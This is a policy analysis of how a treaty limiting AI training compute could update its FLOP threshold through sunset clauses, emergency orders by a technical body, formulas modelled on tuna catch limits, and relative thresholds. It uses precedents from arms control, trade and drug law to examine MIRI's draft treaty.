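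The parties used this procedure after the 2018 nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals, including the Salisbury agent, to the convention's list of the most dangerous substances. The 41-member Council approved the proposal by consensus in January 2019, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision, according to Arms Control Today (2019). Russia then objected within the 90 days allowed for objections. *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) quotes the Russian foreign ministry as calling the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view".

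In February the Council voted down Russia's own proposal, which covered five families of chemicals. The convention also lets a party object to a rejection, and Burundi did so, according to CBW Events' *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). Both proposals therefore went to the full conference in November, with some changes to Russia's, and the parties adopted them together by consensus. Arms Control Today's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after the others accepted its proposal.

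The additions took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. With threefold yearly gains, a frozen compute threshold would have become about six times looser in effect over that time. Still, the objections did not stop the additions, and both sides had a reason to bargain because a vote was possible. If a compute treaty copied the whole procedure, any party could delay a new threshold by some months, but if it copied only the 90-day clause, any party could block one.

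## The number expires unless the parties renew it

A treaty can also give its compute threshold an end date, so that the parties have to act to keep the limit. Sunset clauses like this are common in other fields but rare in AI proposals. MIRI's draft, for example, has "unlimited duration" under Article XV. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a fixed term for a similar cap on training compute, ending with a conference at which the parties vote on an extension. Finke calls this option simple, easy to verify and well supported by precedent, and suggests it as a stopgap while the parties work out better conditions for relaxing the cap. Finke's main recommendation also starts with a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when AI development can safely proceed.

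### Why states put end dates in treaties

Many treaties have time limits. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) found that just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80 percent of the economic agreements in a random sample registered with the United Nations had an end date. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, cites her earlier finding that about half of security treaties have a limited duration, with an average term of five years.

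Koremenos attributes end dates to uncertainty. Events after signing can change who gains from an agreement, and a state that fears being locked into a bad bargain may not sign at all. She tested this idea in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) and found that end dates become more common as uncertainty and states' aversion to risk increase, and less common as they become more burdensome to use. Uncertainty is probably not the whole explanation, since *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal and institutional setting also matters a great deal. But a compute threshold would clearly count as uncertain under her test, which is met if shocks could greatly change the distribution of gains or if nobody knows how the agreement will work in practice.

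The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 raised prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. Koremenos argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that a limited term made the deal possible, because every state had an interest in obeying it for that long and could bargain again afterwards. Later agreements changed the quotas three times, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between 1962 and 1983. She argues that cooperation lasted because the agreements were short.

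Koremenos regards the end of the coffee quotas as a success because the problems behind them had been solved. Producers had reason to disagree, since the price of coffee fell by about half within months after the members failed to agree on new quotas in 1989. The members could still have restored the quotas later. But if a compute limit lapsed, somebody could train a dangerous model, and a later agreement could not undo that.

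End dates may also speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate. Part of the difference may be that governments choose short terms for easier subjects, but it is plausible that end dates also shorten talks, since a government bargains harder over terms that will bind it for longer. Faster talks matter for a compute treaty because AI methods keep improving during negotiations.

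An expiry date also forces a review. Koremenos's earlier paper, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), models states that learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains, then renegotiate with that knowledge. They benefit less from this when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because they learn less from experience. AI progress is noisy in this sense, so after one year the parties might not know whether efficiency had risen twofold or sixfold. A very short term could therefore force them to renegotiate before they had learned much.

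The third advantage is that an outdated limit ends without anyone having to win a vote against it. The usual example is the 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption. In 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group, agreed to control products with longer keys. The limit reportedly had a term of two years and needed unanimous consent for renewal. Faster computers were making short keys unsafe, and that year a purpose-built machine broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. The limit disappeared in December 2000. Accounts often describe this as a lapse for want of renewal, but the members may simply have decided to drop it, because both the United States and the EU had already relaxed their own encryption controls that year. Either way, the end date made it easy to remove an outdated number. A compute threshold, by contrast, usually becomes outdated by permitting too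 much, so expiry removes a limit that needed tightening.

### An expiring ban and an expiring permission

The effect of a sunset clause depends on what expires. In the simple case of a ban at 10^24 FLOP, drafters could put the end date on the ban itself:

> For five years after this treaty enters into force, no party shall carry out or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP. The parties may renew this prohibition by consensus.

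If the parties cannot agree in the fifth year, training of any size becomes legal. Alternatively, drafters could make a stricter ban permanent and put the end date on an exception to it:

> No party shall carry out or permit a training run above 10^22 FLOP. For five years after this treaty enters into force, a party may permit supervised runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. The parties may renew this permission by consensus.

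On the first day, both clauses allow the same runs. But if the permission lapses, the ban's threshold falls to 10^22 FLOP, which is MIRI's monitoring threshold. Licences usually work the same way, because the licensed activity becomes illegal if nobody renews the licence.

The table shows how much each clause allows after expiry if methods improve threefold a year. It gives thresholds in FLOP at starting efficiency.

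| Expiry after | Old ban just before expiry | If the prohibition expires | If the permission expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0 × 10^24 | No limit | 3.0 × 10^22 |
| 2 years | 9.0 × 10^24 | No limit | 9.0 × 10^22 |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10^25 | No limit | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 years | 2.4 × 10^26 | No limit | 2.4 × 10^24 |

Five years is too long a term for the permission. By then, even the strict fallback would allow more than twice what the original ban allowed. If the term were one or two years, expiry would actually tighten the limit.

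The two clauses also put pressure on different parties. Suppose again that the cautious party wants a ban at 10^23 FLOP and the permissive party wants 10^25, and that without any limit someone would train a model with 10^27. If the prohibition is about to expire, both parties prefer renewal, but the cautious party has more to lose. The permissive party can therefore demand a ban as loose as 10^25 in return for its consent.

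The permissive party has more to lose when the permission is about to expire, but the cautious party has hardly any reason to renew it on any terms. After two years, the fallback of 10^22 FLOP allows what 9 × 10^22 FLOP would have allowed at the start, which is almost exactly what the cautious party wants.

A permissive state can foresee this before it signs. It would see the second clause as a ban at 10^22 FLOP with a temporary exception that its rival can end. Koremenos's main argument for end dates, that they reassure states afraid of being locked in, therefore applies to an expiring prohibition but not to an expiring permission. States are less likely to accept the second clause, even though it is safer in a deadlock.

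Drafters could avoid some of this difficulty by using expiring permissions for narrower purposes. Article IV of MIRI's draft lets the technical body authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including runs above the ban's threshold. If each exception had an end date, it would lapse unless the body renewed it, and the general ban would stay in place. By contrast, the draft's emergency changes last thirty days, so if one tightens a threshold and the Executive Council then deadlocks, the looser number returns.

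### Arms limits that expired

The American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons had end dates, and three times they expired without a replacement in force. The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of strategic ballistic missile launchers on both sides for five years. It was meant to give negotiators time to reach a lasting treaty, but they had not finished one when it expired in October 1977. Shortly before the expiry, each government declared that it would keep to the limits during the talks if the other did the same.

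The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, yet both sides broadly respected the SALT limits until the United States exceeded one in 1986. No treaty limiting strategic missiles and bombers was in force from the signing until START I took effect in 1994. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, overlooks this gap when it calls 2026 the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons.

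The declarations of 1977 lasted partly because the Interim Agreement required no inspections, as each side could count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and partly because both governments still wanted a new treaty. Satellites cannot count the FLOP in a training run, so a compute treaty may need inspections, and its parties may no longer want a new agreement when the threshold expires.

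START I allowed inspections, and hundreds took place in its first few years. The treaty expired on 5 December 2009, while diplomats were still negotiating New START. The two presidents promised to keep working in the spirit of the old treaty, and neither side began a build-up. But the right to inspect ended with the treaty. New START entered into force in February 2011 and inspections resumed that April, after a gap of about 16 months.

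In *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, explains the harm from such a gap. Without inspections, intelligence estimates widen from a narrow figure to a range, and commanders then ask for more weapons. The same could happen with a compute treaty if inspectors left the data centres. Each government would have to estimate the size of its rival's training runs and could decide to match the upper estimate.

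New START's limits lasted for almost six years without inspections, while governments relied on their own intelligence. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Before the pandemic, the two sides made 18 inspection visits a year, but the visits stopped in 2020 and never restarted. In early 2023, Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. The US State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

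The end date made the governments reconsider the treaty, with mixed results. New START ran for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five. In late 2020, President Trump offered a shorter extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. President Biden agreed to the full five years in 2021, two weeks after taking office and just before the deadline.

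In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump wanted a better treaty instead. His officials objected that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refused to take part in disarmament talks. Both parties might well have preferred the old limits to none, but the United States let them lapse because it hoped for a better treaty.

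Russia told its parliament on 11 February that it was still observing the limits and would continue only as long as the United States did not exceed them. Russian and American representatives had reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi, which the Kremlin confirmed but Washington did not. A source quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant said that by August, six months after the treaty ended, there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). At the end of September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

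In November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it set no timetable.

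Neither side appears to have announced that it has exceeded the old limits. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva accused Washington of being ready to deploy reserve warheads and refit aircraft for nuclear weapons, but acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, according to Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state media. Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen launch tubes on American submarines, with work to start from March 2026. FAS estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if both sides fully loaded every missile and bomber, though it considers that highly unlikely. The loss of the limits has not visibly led to a build-up so far, but this is harder for outsiders and the two governments to check without inspections or data exchanges.

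These gaps were less dangerous than a gap in a compute treaty would be, because adding warheads to submarines takes many months and governments can reverse it. A facility with 100,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ban, in about 116 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would need about 290 days, still well within the 16 months between START I's last inspections and New START's first. Finke also warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse can prepare before it does. They might stockpile chips and data so they can begin on the first legal day.

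### The 1995 extension

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a treaty can become more durable when it reaches its end date. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. America's European allies objected, and Italy's delegate compared a permanent commitment to an "iron corset" that might burst. Switzerland also opposed an indefinite term, arguing that nuclear technology was developing too fast and unpredictably. According to *The Continent of International Law*, states were still negotiating the treaty's duration six years after talks began. They settled on 25 years from its entry into force in 1970, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

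By 1995 the allies had dropped their objections, and the opposition came from non-aligned states that wanted to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. Onderco describes two of their alternatives as green-light and red-light rolling extensions. A green-light extension would continue the treaty into each new period only if a majority voted for it, while a red-light extension would continue it unless a majority voted to stop it. The United States campaigned for an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted one without a formal vote because a majority clearly supported it. The conference also adopted promises on disarmament and a stronger review process.

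The majority rule was important because a few determined states could have blocked an extension if it had required consensus. The wording of the clause also helped, because it listed only ways of continuing the treaty. It did not say what would happen if no option won a majority.

When the parties extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, non-nuclear states gave up the chance to make its survival depend on disarmament, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. An indefinite extension would have a further drawback for a compute treaty, because a permanent threshold of 10^24 FLOP would loosen as technology improved. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no such number. The parties to a compute treaty could more safely make the rest of the treaty permanent and review only the threshold.

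### How often renewal has to succeed

A limit with short terms must be renewed often, and one failed renewal can end it. In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. They renewed this moratorium by consensus for 28 years, usually for about two years at a time. Several developing countries, including India and South Africa, complained that it cost them revenue. In 2024 the members extended it only until their next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. It lapsed when they did not renew it again.

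The moratorium was a temporary ban on duties, so when it expired, governments could charge them but did not have to. Many trade agreements between smaller groups of countries contain their own bans, which remain in force. Some governments had prepared for the change. In 2018 Indonesia created tariff categories for digital goods with a zero rate that it could raise once the moratorium ended. Finke expects AI developers to make similar preparations.

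Suppose that each renewal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A limit then survives *n* renewals with probability

*p*^*n*.

If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all renewals succeed over ten years is about 60 percent with annual terms and about 90 percent with five-year terms. But a longer term gives the threshold more time to become outdated. When drafting a prohibition that expires unless renewed, negotiators therefore have to balance the risk of a lapse against the risk of an outdated threshold. They can choose short terms more safely for an expiring permission, because a failed renewal tightens the limit.

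### Making expiry less dangerous

A rollover period keeps the old number in force for a fixed time after the term ends, while talks continue. Italy proposed a similar rule for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the treaty would renew automatically after its first term for another term of the same length, and states could leave with six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit. A rollover prevents a limit from lapsing merely because negotiators ran out of time, and it would have covered the gap after START I expired.

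To offset a threefold yearly drift, a compute treaty could divide its threshold by three at each yearly rollover. It must also say how many rollovers it allows. If there is no limit, the end date no longer binds the parties, and if only one is allowed, as in New START, they may face the same deadline again a few years later. The exact end date needs equal care, because governments can dispute whether a rule has expired, as they have over the Security Council's Resolution 2231 on Iran.

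Drafters can also let only the number expire and make the duties to declare training runs, register chips and admit inspectors permanent. After a lapse, each government would still know roughly how large its rivals' runs were, and the parties could restore a limit without rebuilding the inspection system. But a permanent duty does not guarantee inspections, which stopped under New START while the treaty still required them. A state that wanted to train above the expired limit in secret would have an even stronger reason to shut inspectors out.

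In MIRI's draft, if the ban expired before the requirement that American and Chinese inspectors approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, either country could still refuse any large run. The ban's expiry would then have nearly the same result as the expiry of a permission. Drafters who want inspectors only to observe after the ban lapses would also have to end the inspectors' power to refuse runs.

When a majority can renew the limit, as in 1995, no single party can end it by withholding consent. Suppose the nine parties, whose ideal bans are evenly spaced from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, can only renew the ban at 10^24 or let it lapse. If a lapse would mean no limit and runs of 10^27, all nine prefer to renew. The majority rule then mainly stops any one of them from holding out for better terms.

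If the permission expires instead, the threshold falls back to 10^22. At first, eight of the nine parties prefer to renew, and the most cautious is indifferent. With threefold yearly gains, a majority still wants to renew after two years, but the middle party changes sides after about 2.1 years because the old number has become too loose for it. The permission then lapses at the next vote. Majority renewal would let the parties correct for drift without the most permissive state's consent, though the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would be abrupt. This remedy needs a treaty in which many parties vote, because in a two-member body such as MIRI's Executive Council, a majority means both members.

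## A technical body sets an interim number

A treaty can let its technical body set a temporary threshold while the parties argue over a lasting one. MIRI's draft contains a short-lived version of this power. The examples of longer-lasting versions are analogies from other fields, mainly drug control and fisheries.

The head of a technical body can set an interim threshold in a day by signing an order. That speed matters a great deal after a sudden jump in efficiency, such as the one the transformer brought, but little when efficiency improves steadily. If efficiency triples each year, a month's delay loosens a threshold by only about 10 percent.

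The technical body would probably also be the first to notice a jump in training efficiency. Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers must give its staff supervised access to the code and data for every run above the monitoring threshold, and copies of the model on request. Staff might see a run of 10^23 FLOP produce a model that used to take 10^24. If they had to prove this to a hundred governments before acting, they might spread the method that made it possible.

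Experts also have less at stake in the result because they don't own data centres or run for election. They still have some stake, because governments choose and pay them.

### MIRI's thirty-day power

Normally the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can only propose changes to the treaty's technical rules. But if a change is urgent and "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may put it into effect immediately. This power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs approval from the Executive Council, where either founding member can veto it.

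Suppose inspectors find a method that makes training ten times as efficient. The Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day, which preserves its effect. In the two-party example, the permissive member wants a threshold equivalent to 10^25 FLOP at the old efficiency. With the new method, 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to that, so the member refuses to confirm the order. On day 31 the threshold returns to 10^24 FLOP and permits ten times as much effective compute as before the discovery.

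A deadlock therefore restores the old number, and the emergency power only delays its return by a month. Diplomats could use the month to negotiate, but a developer could wait for it to end. A facility with 100,000 H100s running at full speed needs less than three hours to perform 10^24 FLOP.

The draft does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue the order on day 31. It is also unclear whether a Council member may veto the order during the first thirty days. One provision gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions in general, but the emergency clause mentions the veto only for the period after thirty days.

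| Can a member veto before day 30? | Can the Director-General repeat the order? | How long the lower number lasts in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Until the first veto, and at most 30 days |
| Yes | Yes | Until a member vetoes it, and the same applies to each new order |
| No | No | 30 days |
| No | Yes | As long as the Director-General keeps renewing it |

Only the last reading breaks a deadlock. Thirteen orders would cover a year, and 49 would cover the Director-General's four-year term. The Council can recall the Director-General, but presumably only by consensus, so the cautious member could block it. The permissive member might then be bound for years by a number it never accepted, and it would probably insist on closing this loophole before it signed. Drafters could compromise by allowing one or two renewals. Requiring a gap between orders would defeat their purpose, because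 a large facility could complete a run within a day.

The clause also doesn't specify whether an emergency order can raise the ban threshold or only lower it. A Director-General could argue that a rival outside the treaty made it dangerous to leave the threshold where it was. Nobody can undo a training run that finishes during those thirty days, so drafters may want to allow emergency orders only to tighten the limit.

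Article IV also gives the technical body a power that might last longer. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the body can pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it considers them safe. If all runs above 10^23 FLOP count as a class, pausing them would amount to a ban at a lower threshold with no end date. Either Council member could still veto the pause, but a veto would be harder to defend once the body had shown what a particular model could do.

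### Lapse, last or stay within a range

Under MIRI's clause, for example, the interim value lapses unless the parties confirm it. The threshold then returns to the old number, so a party that prefers it can wait for the interim value to lapse.

If the interim number instead stands until the parties replace it, the advantage goes to whoever prefers the technical body's number. In the two-party example, any number from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP would stay, because one party or the other would veto any change. The technical body could therefore set a lasting number anywhere in that range. It would need even less support than under negative consensus, where at least one party has to prefer its proposal to the current number.

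A third variant lets the technical body move the threshold only within a range fixed in the treaty. Parliaments approve the range when they ratify, which makes the result easier to defend. However, the body will eventually reach the bottom of a range set in FLOP. If it may lower the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, it can offset threefold yearly gains for about 2.1 years. After that, it cannot lower the threshold any further, and the threshold starts to fall out of date again.

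The table assumes five years of deadlock, threefold yearly gains and a technical body that tries to preserve the ban's original effect.

| Variant | Ban after five years, in FLOP | What it permits, in FLOP at starting efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses after 30 days, without repeats | 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Stands, but not below 10^23 | 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Stands, but not below 10^22 | 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
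| Stands until replaced | 4.1 × 10^21 | 10^24 |

The fourth variant preserves the effect completely but, like a schedule of threefold cuts, lowers the ban below the monitoring threshold. A range that ends at 10^22 FLOP avoids that problem and loses little of the effect. Drafters could also combine a range with a schedule, for example by letting the body choose a cut anywhere from twofold to sixfold each year.

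### Experts measure and the treaty computes

The parties can leave the experts still less discretion by writing into the treaty the calculation already suggested for negative consensus. Let *C*₀ be the FLOP needed to reach a chosen set of test results when the treaty begins, and *C*(*t*) the FLOP needed to reach the same results after *t* years. If the ban starts at *T*₀, it is then

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ × *C*(*t*) / *C*₀.

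The experts report only *C*(*t*). If the results required 10^22 FLOP at the start and require 2 × 10^21 FLOP later, a ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP falls to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula always compares *C*(*t*) with its value on the first day, so a bad measurement in one year stops affecting the threshold once the experts correct it.

If the treaty also caps how much the threshold can change each year, the cap has to exceed the ordinary rate of progress. Suppose efficiency rises ninefold in the first year and threefold a year afterwards. With a fivefold cap, the threshold catches up in the third year. With a threefold cap it never does, because each later adjustment only matches that year's progress.

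The interim number would then depend heavily on how the experts measure the yearly gain, since existing estimates differ widely. The parties would have to choose the tests and method before knowing the result.

### The tuna formula

Fisheries have used such formulas for years. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), whose members include Japan, Australia and Indonesia, sets a total catch limit for a single valuable species. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010) recount in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* that the Commission struggled for almost a decade to agree on that limit because scientists were unsure how many fish there were. According to CCSBT's technical specification, conflicting views about how to resolve the uncertainty and the lack of an agreed way to turn scientific advice into a number also made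 agreement difficult. Uncertainty about the rate of progress could easily cause the same problem for parties to a compute treaty.

The commission's scientists tested candidate formulas in simulations of the fishery that covered the plausible range of conditions, and the members adopted one in 2011. The formula normally sets the catch limit for three years at a time, and no change may exceed 3,000 tonnes. Under CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011), the members "shall set" the limit from the formula's result unless they decide otherwise based on information the formula does not use. The commission decides unanimously, so any member that liked the result could block a departure from it. But the members still had to adopt the limit themselves, and the resolution did not say what would happen if one refused.

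CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) shows the current formula at work. It uses genetic tagging of young fish, the catch rates of Japanese longline boats, and a genetic method that estimates the adult population by finding close relatives among sampled fish. The tagging result was neutral, which counts as 1, and the other two added 0.36132 and 0.00841. The multiplier was therefore

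(1 + 0.36132 + 0.00841) × 1 = 1.36973.

This would have raised the existing limit of 20,647 tonnes by 7,633 tonnes. The cap reduced the increase to 3,000 tonnes, making the new limit 23,647 tonnes a year.

The members adopted that number in 2026 for the years 2027 to 2029, according to CCSBT. Their scientists had found that the latest catch rate was high enough to count as an exceptional circumstance, but they judged the risk low and stood by their advice. The stock's estimated reproductive output has reached 28 percent of its original level. In 2010, the population was only 5 percent of its historical size, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025).

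Other fisheries have followed. ICCAT (2022), the Atlantic tuna commission, adopted a formula for bluefin and acknowledged that it had often struggled to set catch limits. In the Pacific, talks on bluefin quotas deadlocked in July 2026. AgNavigator's *Tuna talks progress* (2026) reports that a month later the negotiators agreed on a formula for the 2027 and 2028 quotas, which raised the total by about 18 percent. They also raised the formula's cap on quota changes for those two years. A meeting record from the WCPFC, one of the two commissions involved, notes that the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, urged against making such ad hoc changes again.

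The tuna formula has been easier to follow than a compute formula would be, because it has not yet required a cut. The catch limit has risen from 9,449 tonnes in 2010 and 2011 to 23,647, whereas a compute formula would require a cut almost every year. But tuna members also have to divide the catch among themselves, and in 2025 Indonesia demanded a much larger share. A threshold on the size of each run needs no such division because it applies equally to everyone.

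The members have also loosened their commitment to the formula. When they replaced it in 2019, the secretariat's draft kept the clause that they "shall set" the limit from the result (CCSBT, *Adoption of a new Management Procedure*, 2019). The version they adopted omits this clause, and the formula now only guides the limit. Mongabay reports that members may now also consider data from the sashimi market and from Australian tuna ranches. They have still followed the formula, but a compute treaty could not rely on its members to do the same when the formula requires a cut.

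### Provisional control of new drugs

The UN drug conventions allow interim controls on a substance before its assessment is complete. Under Article 3 of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a government or the World Health Organization (WHO) can notify the UN of a substance that may need control. While the WHO assesses it, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of member states, may require all parties to apply the controls for Schedule I, the convention's standard list for drugs such as heroin. These controls last until the commission makes its final decision.

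This reverses the roles in MIRI's draft. Governments impose the interim control by majority vote, and the experts work more slowly. The convention already specifies the controls, so nobody has to choose a number. A compute treaty could copy this by listing a stricter threshold in advance, which a majority could activate while the technical body studied a suspected jump in efficiency. With only two Council members, however, a majority would again require both to agree.

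Governments adopted a weaker version of this power in the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. Article 2 only requires parties to examine whether to apply controls provisionally, so each can decline. That convention covered many medicines with large legal markets, which probably made governments more cautious. AI also has large legal markets, so states may prefer the weaker version.

The commission appears to have used its 1961 power rarely, so there is little evidence of how it works in a dispute. National law offers more evidence. In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration imposed a two-year ban on a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress had two years' notice but still extended the ban repeatedly before making it permanent in 2025, which suggests that thirty days is very short for a political decision.

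### Blocked appointments, missing data and capture

Governments that dislike an expert body's decisions can try to disable it, as the United States did by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. MIRI's draft is vulnerable to this because the Council appoints the Director-General and adopts the budget by consensus. The Director-General issues emergency orders, so if the post fell vacant, perhaps nobody could. A treaty can guard against this by keeping the incumbent in office until a successor takes over and continuing the previous budget until the Council adopts another.

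A formula needs fewer decisions from officials, but it still needs data. In 2015 the tuna commission decided to end the aerial survey that supplied data for its first formula, so it needed a new formula in 2019. The genetic tagging programme that replaced the survey later ran short of money too. The members restored full funding in October 2025, but only for the following year.

If the threshold stays the same whenever the experts cannot measure progress, a state that wants a looser limit gains by cutting the experts' budget. Drafters could remove this incentive by including a fallback rate, such as cutting the threshold to a third each year, that applies until a new measurement is available. That state would then want the measurements, at least if it thought progress was slower than the fallback rate assumes.

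Experts may also favour the governments or companies they came from. The tuna members' scientists designed the candidate formulas, and the most influential of the three inputs comes from Japan's fishing fleet. That input accounted for almost all of the increase in 2025, although some of the scientists had concerns about how they evaluated it. AI developers could likewise keep their best methods out of supervised runs to make measured progress look slow. The technical body could counter this by training small reference models itself.

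Choosing the formula in advance partly protects against capture, since a state cannot be sure which method will favour it in five years. MIRI's emergency power lacks this protection, because a Director-General acts alone and may have to keep the evidence confidential. Requiring two deputies from different countries to agree would be a safeguard, and would delay an order by perhaps a day. The Council could also be allowed to overrule an order by majority instead of giving each member a veto, though this only helps once the Council has more than two members. The treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already uses a Council majority for technical changes.

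### Whether the number binds at home

A treaty body may adopt a number that national courts will not enforce. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit considered a similar problem under the Montreal Protocol, which banned most use of the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005 but let the parties agree on exemptions for critical uses. After a deadlock in 2003, they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, on condition that it took existing stocks into account and minimised use. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for ignoring those conditions.

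The court ruled for the agency. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judges Randolph and Edwards (2006) concluded that the parties' later decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that implements the protocol, and that federal courts could not enforce them. Randolph, writing for the court, compared the decisions to a speed limit of 45 miles an hour that the parties to a treaty on saving fuel later agree on. He argued that nobody would think such an agreement changed American law, and that if later decisions did have that effect, Congress might have unconstitutionally handed lawmaking power to an international body. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, noted that this passage attracted particular attention.

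A developer that exceeded an interim threshold could use the same argument in its defence. But the ruling is narrow. Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the holding was "precise and limited", and that these decisions filled gaps in the treaty and did not interpret its terms. The Clean Air Act also defines the protocol to include "adjustments", which are separate decisions that let the parties change the phase-out schedules without ratification. Both sides agreed that the exemptions were not adjustments.

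Congress could therefore define an AI treaty to include later changes to its thresholds. The court did not decide whether such a law would be constitutional, and given its concern about delegation, someone would probably challenge it. Congress has also been wary of open-ended commitments. After a 1997 adjustment set the 2005 deadline for methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter.

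The formula-bound version has the best chance of surviving a challenge, because Congress would enact the formula and the technical body would supply only a measurement. Congress could also have a domestic agency check the measurement and issue the resulting number as its own rule. This suits a yearly revision better than a thirty-day order, because ordinary American rulemaking takes months, although agencies can act faster in an emergency.

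MIRI's inspectors could also enforce an interim number. If Congress made it illegal to start a run above 10^22 FLOP without the inspectors' written approval, they could refuse any run above the interim threshold, even if that threshold were not American law. However, one of the two inspectors represents China, and a statute that let a Chinese official stop an American company's training run would make the question of delegation even more serious.

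## The number follows the largest training run

A technical body can only set an interim number or feed a formula while governments keep it staffed and funded. A relative threshold needs little more than a record of past training runs. The treaty defines it as a fraction or multiple *k* of the largest run to date. If that run took *M* FLOP, the threshold is

*T* = *k* × *M*.

When a developer completes a larger run, the threshold rises without a vote.

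No AI treaty proposal appears to tie its threshold to the largest training run. The compute thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed are fixed numbers, from 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Relative thresholds come from research on regulation and from an American export rule.

The case for tying the threshold to the largest training run is strongest when the threshold decides whom inspectors supervise. Unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear first in the largest models, so a small staff should probably look there. As the largest run grows, older and cheaper models drop out of supervision, and so do universities and small companies that train at the scale of earlier frontier models.

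A fixed threshold covers more developers every year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, counted two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and over 40 in 2023. It suggests that monitoring thresholds may need to rise as frontier training compute grows. By May 2025 the total had reached at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

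### How many models each kind of threshold catches

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared fixed and relative thresholds. They projected how much compute developers will use for training each year, assumed a share for the largest model, and divided the rest among smaller models in line with past patterns. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90 percent intervals). They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. By contrast, for a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could plan its staff around.

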